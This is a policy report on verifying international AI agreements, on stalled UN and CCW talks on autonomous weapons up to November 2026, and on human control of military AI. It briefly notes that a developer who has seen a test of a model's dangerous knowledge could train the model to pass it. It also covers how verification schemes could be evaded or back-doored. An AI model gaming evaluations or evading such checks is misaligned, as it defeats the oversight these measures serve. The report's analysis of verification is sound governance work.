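A cap on what models can do would also require inspectors to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. MIRI expects minimal tools for this soon, but notes that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

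### Keeping secrets during an inspection

The trade-off between transparency and security is severe for AI because so much of its value is in files. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, and anyone who reads the training code may learn how to build a better one. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that nobody can guarantee what a human inspector will remember. But both sides can read a computer program in advance and confirm that it will pass on only the agreed result.

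Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, in which each party encrypts its data and releases it only to an approved program on particular hardware. The parties receive the result without seeing each other's data. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method at scale now for commercial models. But the industry designed it for business customers, and Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets against the United States or China.

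For those secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. While a developer trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify the code and data without revealing either. The developer later brings the code and data to the neutral centre, where any change would show up as a mismatch with the commitments. If they match, the other side's tests run on the code and data, and only the verdict leaves the centre. The tests can also stay secret, which matters because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who had seen it could train the model to pass.

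Limiting how much data leaves the building protects large secrets well. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a million pass-or-fail verdicts fit into 125 kilobytes. Small secrets are harder to protect this way, since a useful training trick might fit into a sentence. The two sides would therefore also need rules about what they may test.

In April 2026 Harack still described this system as something to be researched and built. Armed forces might also want inspectors to learn what a military data centre had computed only after the information had lost its value. This delay might make inspection acceptable, but it would also give a state that cheated more time to benefit before anyone noticed.

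### People who might talk

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret partly because they employ so many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who build and run the data centres. If 500 people know of a violation and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With 20 people it is less than 10%, so a government that planned to cheat would use a small, carefully chosen team. Using a small team becomes easier as AI takes over more of the research.

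Whistleblowers would need protection from their own governments, since an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face prison. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a false declaration. Inspectors would meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence someone unnoticed. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help.

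Such programmes could start sooner than most of the technical methods. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage as three of six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement, though they admit that nobody knows how reliable these three would be. Harack and colleagues think methods based on personnel are less suitable as the main support of an agreement. Their caution seems justified, because a whistleblower's safety would depend on the government that had something to hide.

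Several imperfect methods can work well together. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven in eight, more than the seven-ninths needed in the earlier example with the larger prize. They would catch fewer if the same small group could defeat all three. Baker and colleagues outline a defence against every evasion they identified, but nobody has tested most of the technical layers against a capable opponent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to get round a proposed system, and governments could hold these before agreeing on any cap.

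Inspectors will sometimes find evidence that is odd but not conclusive. Baker and colleagues propose escalating gradually, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and then perhaps a temporary halt to use of the suspect chips.

### Software that changes a weapon

A large data centre takes up land and draws power for as long as it runs, but whether a drone can attack without a person's approval may depend entirely on its software. The drone's owner could show inspectors a version that waits for approval and install another after they leave, without changing how the drone looks. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

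They consider several workarounds. A state could open up a weapon to show that its AI has no access to the firing mechanism. Inspectors would have to repeat the check across all weapons of that type, and would probably learn a lot about the weapon that is unrelated to AI. Even then, an automated system elsewhere could send the order to fire, although the weapon would depend on a communications link that an enemy might jam. Alternatively, a state could show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy.

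A weapon could also produce a fingerprint of the software it is running, which inspectors could compare with that of an approved version. The hardware for this is speculative, and someone would still need physical access to the weapon. A stricter design would tie each weapon permanently to one approved model, but that would rule out software updates, which can be frequent.

Harack and colleagues judge that states' ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of serious effort. A training cap would cover large military models, since developers train those in data centres. It would do much less to limit the models inside weapons because, as Baker and colleagues note, a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

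### The dispute over location checks

Even a simple check can fail if the side being checked does not trust the tool. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks for exported AI chips to catch smuggling.

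On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. A back door is a hidden feature that gives an outsider access to a device. The regulator cited both American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and reports that Nvidia had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, publicly opposed building back doors or kill switches into any chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them.

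China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have been partly commercial. But the suspicion was not absurd, since researchers openly discuss chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive confirmation that their owner is following the rules. Baker and colleagues include such chips among their options and acknowledge that a state could abuse them against a rival. A government that depends on foreign chips would find it hard to distinguish this mechanism from a kill switch.

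Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter either. According to Harack and colleagues, outsiders can see little of how companies design and make advanced chips, and nobody can examine a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it. They describe a similar problem that arose when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal. Pakistan feared that the technology would also let Washington stop it from using its weapons, and no method then available could resolve the doubt.

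The proposed location check was also one-sided, since the United States would have used it to enforce its export rules on other countries. Under a treaty, both sides could use the same monitoring devices, built to a simple public design, and take a random sample apart to look for anything not in the design. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could manufacture such devices together, because most of the devices would not need the most advanced factories.

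Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement for chips that would need regular permission to run, in which the inspected state would issue the permissions itself while the other side watched. The other side could see how many chips were in use but could not turn them off. A state worried about sabotage would probably find this easier to accept, although its rival would lose a quick way to stop a violation.

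### What rivals could research together

Scientists from rival countries could work on these problems before their governments agree on a cap. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of possible cooperation: verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and the testing of models. They ask whether work in each area would make AI more dangerous in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They find that verification and protocols are the least risky.

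Verification suits joint work because much of it only confirms a claim that a developer has already made. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used would probably not help anyone build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest working together on ways to identify AI-generated content and on audits whose results outsiders can check, such as an audit of whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. They also suggest joint work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

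Some of these projects are safer than others. Formal verification might reveal properties of a system that its developers did not know about. Work on chip hardware could require detailed knowledge of a rival's technology, though devices that do not depend on the chip's design might avoid this. A partner could also build in a "verification backdoor" that would later let it feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest managing that risk by developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. They compare the risks of cooperation but do not try to measure its benefits, so the projects they rank as safest may not be the ones that would benefit rivals most.

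Such work already has a base. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the United States and China collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, though the two governments have done much less together. Joint development would also make both sides more likely to trust the resulting tools. The dispute over the H20 suggests that this trust is as important as whether the tools work.

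Governments can make later inspections easier on their own. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could one day visit without seeing anything else of value. Choosing a suitable site at the start is much cheaper than moving a data centre later.

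## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Negotiators have argued for more than a decade about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at all, and in November 2026 they put off that decision until 2028. They have hardly reached the problem of checking a weapon's software.

### From the first meetings to November 2026

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a group of government experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that delegates from 88 states met in this group for a week in August 2018 and recommended only that they keep exploring "options for an outcome". The parties could have opened negotiations at their Sixth Review Conference in 2021 but again failed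 to agree. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia, both of which were already investing heavily in such weapons.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW parties instead told their expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The group, which had ten days of formal meetings a year, could set out what an agreement might contain but could not negotiate one or decide whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this tied the convention to three years of low ambition.

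Support for negotiations grew during those three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 such states. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55% of its members.

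The experts adopted their report early on 5 September 2026, and the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference chose a softer verb, which news reports give as "develop" or "elaborate". Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts would work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

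This mandate goes further than the last one because the experts can now write an instrument instead of listing what might go into it. But one state can still block the text, its legal form or both. In September the American delegation had said the group would need several years and more meetings, however the new mandate was worded. The United States got two more years of expert work without promising to accept the result.

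### What the experts agreed in September

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a week later at a meeting to prepare the review conference. His summary is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. It confirms that international humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies to such systems, and that compliance requires control and human judgment. It also sets out measures on responsibility and ways to reduce risks. It takes a two-tier approach, with prohibitions on systems that cannot comply with the law and restrictions on others.

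The chair had to cut a lot from the text to get consensus. Human Rights Watch says the cuts included references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. It blames the United States and Russia, among others. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The text also omits the ban the Red Cross wanted on weapons that target people.

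The chair removed one paragraph from the draft because he could not find wording that satisfied both sides, as he explained in another United Nations transcript. The paragraph used "shall", which some delegations rejected because it is treaty language, but "should" would have made existing legal duties sound optional. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

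The remaining text is mostly general principles. The Red Cross said the report does not turn its findings into guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, the main military powers had agreed for the first time on a description of an autonomous weapon, and supporters of a treaty thought negotiations could start from the text.

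### Who wants a treaty

Russia took the plainest position, telling the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also thinks autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. It accepts that people must keep control over these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

The United States is less categorical. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that it wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Its delegates praised the September report and proposed further work, including voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. They did not rule out a treaty in September, but the United States opposed a binding agreement in November.

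China's position is harder to classify, because a state with its stated views could eventually sign a treaty or use those views to delay one for another decade. China says it supports further development of rules for new technologies within the CCW, and that the next mandate should be acceptable to everyone. It also asks for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence, and has argued for a narrow definition of the weapons in question.

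India called the agreed elements a strong foundation but wanted the group to keep deliberating. It argued that states face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise new technologies, since many components of autonomous weapons also have civilian uses. Pakistan, its rival, joined the states calling for negotiations, possibly because a country that expects to be outspent has more to gain from limits. Israel said only that the report did not settle the form of any future agreement and that it was ready to keep talking.

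Turkey opposed a treaty more explicitly than the United States or Russia, the opponents that press accounts usually name. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on the experts' last day that their work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Getting a treaty would therefore have taken more than removing the American and Russian objections.

By September, Brazil was speaking for 47 states that wanted negotiations, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all make advanced weapons. Algeria had made a similar statement for the African parties, which added that rules must not stop them from acquiring technology they need for legitimate defence. Austria wants common rules because it fears that differing national interpretations would undermine the law.

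The Red Cross's concerns go beyond the battlefield. In the May 2025 speech *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), the ICRC's Spoljaric warned that armed groups could get these weapons and that police might use them. She argued that rules must be in place before the weapons are widely used. At the preparatory meeting, the Red Cross delegate stressed to the parties that the old mandate was over and that the obvious next step was to create the instrument.

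### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes a few weeks before the full Assembly. More than 160 states supported the 2023 resolution, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 committee votes in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026 there were 163.

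The vote totals have barely changed, but some important states have changed their votes. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. India moved some way in the other direction, voting against in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2026.

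The change in the United States' vote may not reflect a change in policy, because the resolutions also changed. The 2023 text called on states to address the risks of autonomous weapons, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. But American policy had probably hardened too, since the United States also voted against a much weaker text in December 2025. That resolution arranged informal discussions about military AI in general, and 167 states supported it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

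### The missing definition

Until September 2026, states could say that they had not agreed on what a treaty would cover. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in October 2025, Liu (2025) expected that disputes over the definition and over human control might prevent the experts from reaching consensus, and that even with consensus, treaty negotiations might not begin before the end of 2026. The experts reached consensus, but negotiations did not follow.

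States found it hard to agree on a definition because small changes in wording would include or exclude whole classes of weapon. The draft in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The United States and China wanted changes, as shown in the opening session of the final week in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

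| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The system can engage a target "with lethal force" | People designed the system to kill people, and it is capable of doing so |
| A person sets criteria for possible targets in advance | The system can still count as autonomous | Delete the sentence that says so, because it might bring in existing missiles |

A drone built to destroy radar stations might also be able to find and attack a truck with people in it. The American wording would cover this drone because of what it can do. Under the Chinese wording, its owner could argue that it isn't covered because nobody designed it to kill people. The chair warned against using design as a test, and on the last day he recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. On this point the result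 is closer to the American position.

The other main dispute was about how much a person has to decide before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. The draft excluded a system if the people behind the attack had chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Pakistan and the Red Cross saw a loophole. If "the tanks in this district" counts as a specific group, a weapon that searches the district for a day and picks which tanks to hit is not autonomous, and the definition covers almost nothing. The chair answered that a group has to be something like a particular formation that people have identified themselves, so the definition still covers a weapon if they name only a category and the machine picks targets within it.

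Brazil raised a case that this answer does not settle. A drone might be ordered to hit one particular target and then circle for hours or days before finding it, and civilians may have moved in by then. Brazil wanted to exclude a weapon from the definition only if people had also decided the time and circumstances of the attack. Much also depends on a statement the chair read out, and a state could later dispute how much authority that statement has.

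These gaps matter but don't explain the outcome in November. Pakistan pointed out that no agreement under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and the September text allows states to revise the definition later. States that want a treaty are content to settle the remaining cases while negotiating it.

### Weapons that armies want

Autonomy is most useful when communications fail. A remotely operated drone can become useless if an enemy jams its radio link, but a drone that can finish the attack alone will carry on. Turkey made a similar argument to the experts, saying that some systems must keep limited autonomy to complete their missions or defend themselves under electronic or cyber attack.

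Evidence of autonomous weapons being used in actual wars is limited. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not in widespread use. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much a person decided in a given attack. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres towards a vehicle its pilot has chosen is useful against jamming, but it would probably fall outside the September definition.

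The talks had already failed to produce negotiations in 2018 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so battlefield success in that war cannot have caused the deadlock. But governments can oppose limits on a weapon because they expect it to be useful, and several of the states that resist a treaty are developing autonomous weapons. The war has probably strengthened that expectation.

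But military interest does not always lead to opposition. Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to want these weapons, called the experts' draft a solid basis for an outcome. It asked the experts to consider military necessity alongside humanity, and warned that any instrument would only be as effective as states' readiness to accept it. France and Germany also support negotiations, perhaps because they expect a two-tier treaty to let them keep most of what they want to build. A government that hopes to lead in military AI has more to lose from agreeing to limits before it knows what the technology will be able to do.

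### Does existing law already cover it?

No state at the talks denies that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Russia concludes that nothing more is needed. But Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to judge whether an attack is proportionate.

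The belief that existing law is good enough does not seem to be the only reason states object to new rules, since in September they had trouble writing down what that law requires. Existing law may be sufficient in principle, but states do not agree on what it requires of a programmer or a commander. Brazil complained that the report left out even the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit, which Brazil regards as existing law. The United States listed how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons among the subjects that needed more work.

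Turkey had a better reason for caution because it never joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. Rules can also become binding on all states through custom, if states follow them consistently in the belief that the law requires it. Turkey feared that the report's frequent use of "must" would help make rules it had never accepted binding in this way. It joined the consensus after stating for the record that the report created no new obligations. This worked for a non-binding report but would not work for a treaty, whose purpose is to create obligations.

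The United States prefers national guidelines, which could clarify the law without a treaty. A government can write them quickly and fit them to its own forces, but it can also change them quickly, and a rival has no right to complain if it does.

### One objection is enough

Of the reasons there is no treaty, the consensus rule has the clearest documented effect. A majority of the parties wanted negotiations before the review conference, and during the conference Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The parties would very likely have begun negotiating if a simple majority vote had been enough. The deleted paragraph with "shall" shows that the rule affected the text long before anyone had to use a veto.

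It also lets states slow down work unrelated to the content of a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes earlier meetings at which some states prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. When the experts met on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the rules only on condition that outside organisations did not accuse any state. In November, disputes over procedure stopped the conference from reviewing how well parties were applying the convention's existing protocols.

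The consensus rule explains less than its critics suggest. It has kept willing states from getting a treaty under the CCW, but even if the parties adopted a protocol by majority vote, the United States and Russia could stay out without being bound by it.

States can have reasons to block a treaty that they need not join. Turkey worries about customary law, and India worries about stigma. A treaty would also give allies and voters a standard for judging a government that stayed outside. States that object evidently expect the treaty to affect them anyway, which is some encouragement to those who want to write one without them.

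Consensus has benefits too. Because of it, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted a text that says using autonomous weapons requires control and human judgment. A majority could have adopted stronger language, but probably without those states.

### A treaty without the main producers

The General Assembly could open negotiations by a vote, and no state would have a veto. States that have not joined the CCW could take part as equals. Nigeria, for example, attended the experts' meetings only as an observer. Stop Killer Robots had urged the Assembly to open negotiations before the review conference. Panama suggested working within the convention, under its article on proposals for new protocols. It added that if the experts got no mandate to negotiate, they should meet for at most five days a year.

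Singapore made the most direct case against negotiating outside the CCW, saying that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and operate these weapons did not join. South Korea, India and South Africa warned against splitting the work between forums, though South Africa does want negotiations within the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would therefore start with fewer members than the 163 votes suggest, at least until supporters of a treaty gave up on the CCW talks in Geneva.

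The number of members would also be a poor measure of a treaty's effect, because a state that has no autonomous weapons and no enemy that uses them gives up very little by renouncing them. If a state with more at stake joined and its rival did not, it would be in the position of the player in the earlier payoff table who shows restraint while the other races. Ukraine, for example, would be unlikely to give up a useful weapon that Russia kept.

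The effect of such a treaty would depend heavily on which weapons it prohibited. States could easily accept a ban on unpredictable weapons, even if rivals stayed out, because armies have little use for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. But that ban might not change much. A ban on weapons that target people would require states to give up more, but it would also protect more people. If France, Germany and Pakistan joined, it would restrain some producers, and companies in those countries might stop supplying parts for prohibited weapons made elsewhere, though the states with the largest programmes could continue them.

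The treaty's supporters may gain more from the threat of moving talks out of the CCW than from moving them now. Russia said that discussing these weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and India opposes parallel sets of rules. Both would rather keep the subject in the CCW, where they have a veto, so they have a reason to offer something in 2028 if they believe that the supporters will otherwise move the talks to New York. So far many supporters have said how much they value the CCW, which makes the threat less convincing. Brazil came closest to making it when it said that the CCW was the best path but that the aim could not wait indefinitely.

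Waiting until 2028 also carries a risk that nobody can estimate well. If few armies use autonomous weapons by then, supporters of a treaty will have lost little and may have a better text to take to another forum. But if armies have reorganised around these weapons, even some states that now support a treaty may find that joining would require them to give up too much. The CCW parties banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them.

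## Why do states endorse human control but not bind themselves to it?

Most military AI never fires a weapon, so even a strong CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly apply to it. Some systems recommend targets for a person to approve. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Other systems suggest plans to commanders. AI could also become part of nuclear command, control and communications, the network a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces.

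Governments regularly say that humans must stay in control of AI, but they have not accepted a binding rule on how to ensure this. The United States has recently rejected even non-binding texts that it might once have signed.

### What the presidents agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published a statement to that effect and that China's official summary echoed it. The promise is narrow, but it is specific enough that a machine launching nuclear missiles on its own would clearly break it.

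The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of his description. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

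A rule about any military decision would cover a strike by a single drone, but a rule about launching major operations might cover only the decision to start a campaign, which no government seems eager to hand to a computer. According to the US-funded broadcaster VOA, the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so nobody can look up which rule the presidents meant. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

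### An officer with four minutes per target

The phrase "human control" leaves a lot open. Suppose a system recommends 120 targets to an officer during an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes. A proper check takes 20 minutes, because the officer has to look at the original images, find out who else is in the building and think about what the system may have misidentified. The officer therefore has time to check only 24 targets and approves the other 96 almost without looking.

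If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the shift includes six mistakes. If the officer picks 24 targets at random to check and catches every mistake among them, that will stop only about one of the six, and the other five or so will become strikes on the wrong people.

The officer's government can truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even though a machine chose most of the targets. Two rival governments could therefore both endorse human control without changing what they do. Under Bessent's loosest version of human control, an army could even remove the officer, as long as a general had ordered the campaign.

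Real pressure would probably make human review weaker than the arithmetic suggests. An operator can approve a target with one click, but may have to explain the delay to a superior after rejecting one. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, add that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a person's judgment, which encourages operators to rely on it too much. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese and American contributors to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, observes that in many systems the human nominally in charge does little more than give formal approval.

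Other common phrases have the same problem. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the CCW's experts agreed that states must retain "human responsibility" for decisions to use weapons. The officer in the example is responsible for all 120 strikes and could be punished for the five mistakes, even though the officer had no time to prevent them.

Governments could write a more specific rule, such as requiring an officer to spend at least 20 minutes on each target. But one officer could then approve only 24 targets in a shift, so the army would need five officers to do what one did before. A rival that ignored the rule could strike five times as fast with the same staff. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this kind of choice a "prisoner's dilemma" in February 2026. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is plausible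 only if the understanding doesn't slow anyone down.

Rivals could not easily check whether a state was following such a rule either. Inspectors would struggle to confirm what software a weapon runs, and would find it even harder to learn how long an officer looked at a screen.

States have defensible reasons to leave parts of a human control rule unspecified. A crew defending a ship against a missile does not have 20 minutes to decide, so a universal minimum decision time would be unworkable. Sun wants the rule to depend on the task, with strict human control for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, and much looser control for some reconnaissance and logistics. Careful checking also has military value, since strikes on the wrong people waste ammunition and make enemies. A government that believes this can require such checks of its own forces without waiting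 for a treaty.

Sun also argues that states should be able to demonstrate that human control is real. They could mix false recommendations with good ones during exercises and count how many of the false ones officers reject. If officers approved nine out of ten of the false ones, their control would be mostly nominal, however many signatures the procedure required. A government could publish the result without revealing real targets, although a rival would have to trust the figures.

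### The vote on nuclear command

In 2025 Mexico gave the nuclear powers a chance to put their position on record at the UN. Its modest draft resolution on AI in nuclear command created no new mechanism or process and had no effect on the budget, Mexico's delegate said, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt backed the draft but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition in the search for agreement and that the nuclear powers still did not support it.

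The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the promise that Biden and Xi had made a year earlier. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

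Part of the explanation may be that the resolution goes further than the promise. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly demanded human control over whole command systems. Suppose an AI warning system tells a president that missiles will land in 12 minutes, and the president orders a counter-attack. This keeps the promise because a human made the decision, but everything the president knew came from a machine. Mennesson and Harjani warn that developers have little data to train or test such a system, and that an enemy could tamper with the data without anyone noticing until a crisis.

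The wider scope does not explain the Western votes, though. France delivered the *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. They restated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" presumably includes early warning. Their stated objection was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI.

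That complaint is partly fair. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and leaves out the possibility that AI could help people recognise a false alarm. Japan abstained for a similar reason, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Yet *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, published by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, notes that the wording does not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command. A government that accepted the demand and only wanted a more balanced text could have abstained, as Japan did.

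Mennesson and Harjani argue, more convincingly, that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even non-binding resolutions can create. The statement France read out fits this explanation, because in it the three governments also rejected any argument that the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which they have not joined, contributes to customary law. The Assembly had also urged nuclear states to publish policies showing how they keep people in control, but states say little about their command systems, probably because an enemy could use the information to plan an attack on them.

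Russia and Pakistan objected for other reasons. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan complained that the text left out differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose.

Even the text's supporters meant different things by human control. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for "total and uncompromised human control". Switzerland complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons. A definition strict enough for Zimbabwe might have lost Mexico some of its 118 votes.

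Some states are still calling for human control. ETV Bharat reported on 5 December 2026 that 75 states that are committed to eliminating nuclear weapons had called for full human control over them at a conference on the treaty banning such weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### Is the United Nations the problem?

The American government says it objects to the UN as the forum for controlling AI. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on military AI in general, which passed in committee by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, under Trump, it voted against a similar text. In its *Explanation of vote after the vote*, it rejected any UN attempt to control AI as a violation of national sovereignty, but welcomed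 talks with other countries outside the UN.

It has kept to the first half of that position. The 2025 resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare reports that participants discussed options from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. They agreed on little except that more talks would be useful, and Russia opposed anything binding. In October the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

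The United States has also pulled back from a process outside the UN. Since 2023 governments have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce only non-binding texts. About 60 governments endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. Reports at the time included China among them, though later accounts leave it out. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit, and 58 countries had endorsed it by November 2024.

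At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* lists Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine among the signatories. The declaration's 20 principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. States would share information about their national oversight, but only where consistent with national security.

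| Text or statement | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed, according to reports at the time |
| US Political Declaration, February 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Two presidents | Agreed | Agreed |
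| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions | Voted against | Abstained |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | Did not sign | Did not sign |
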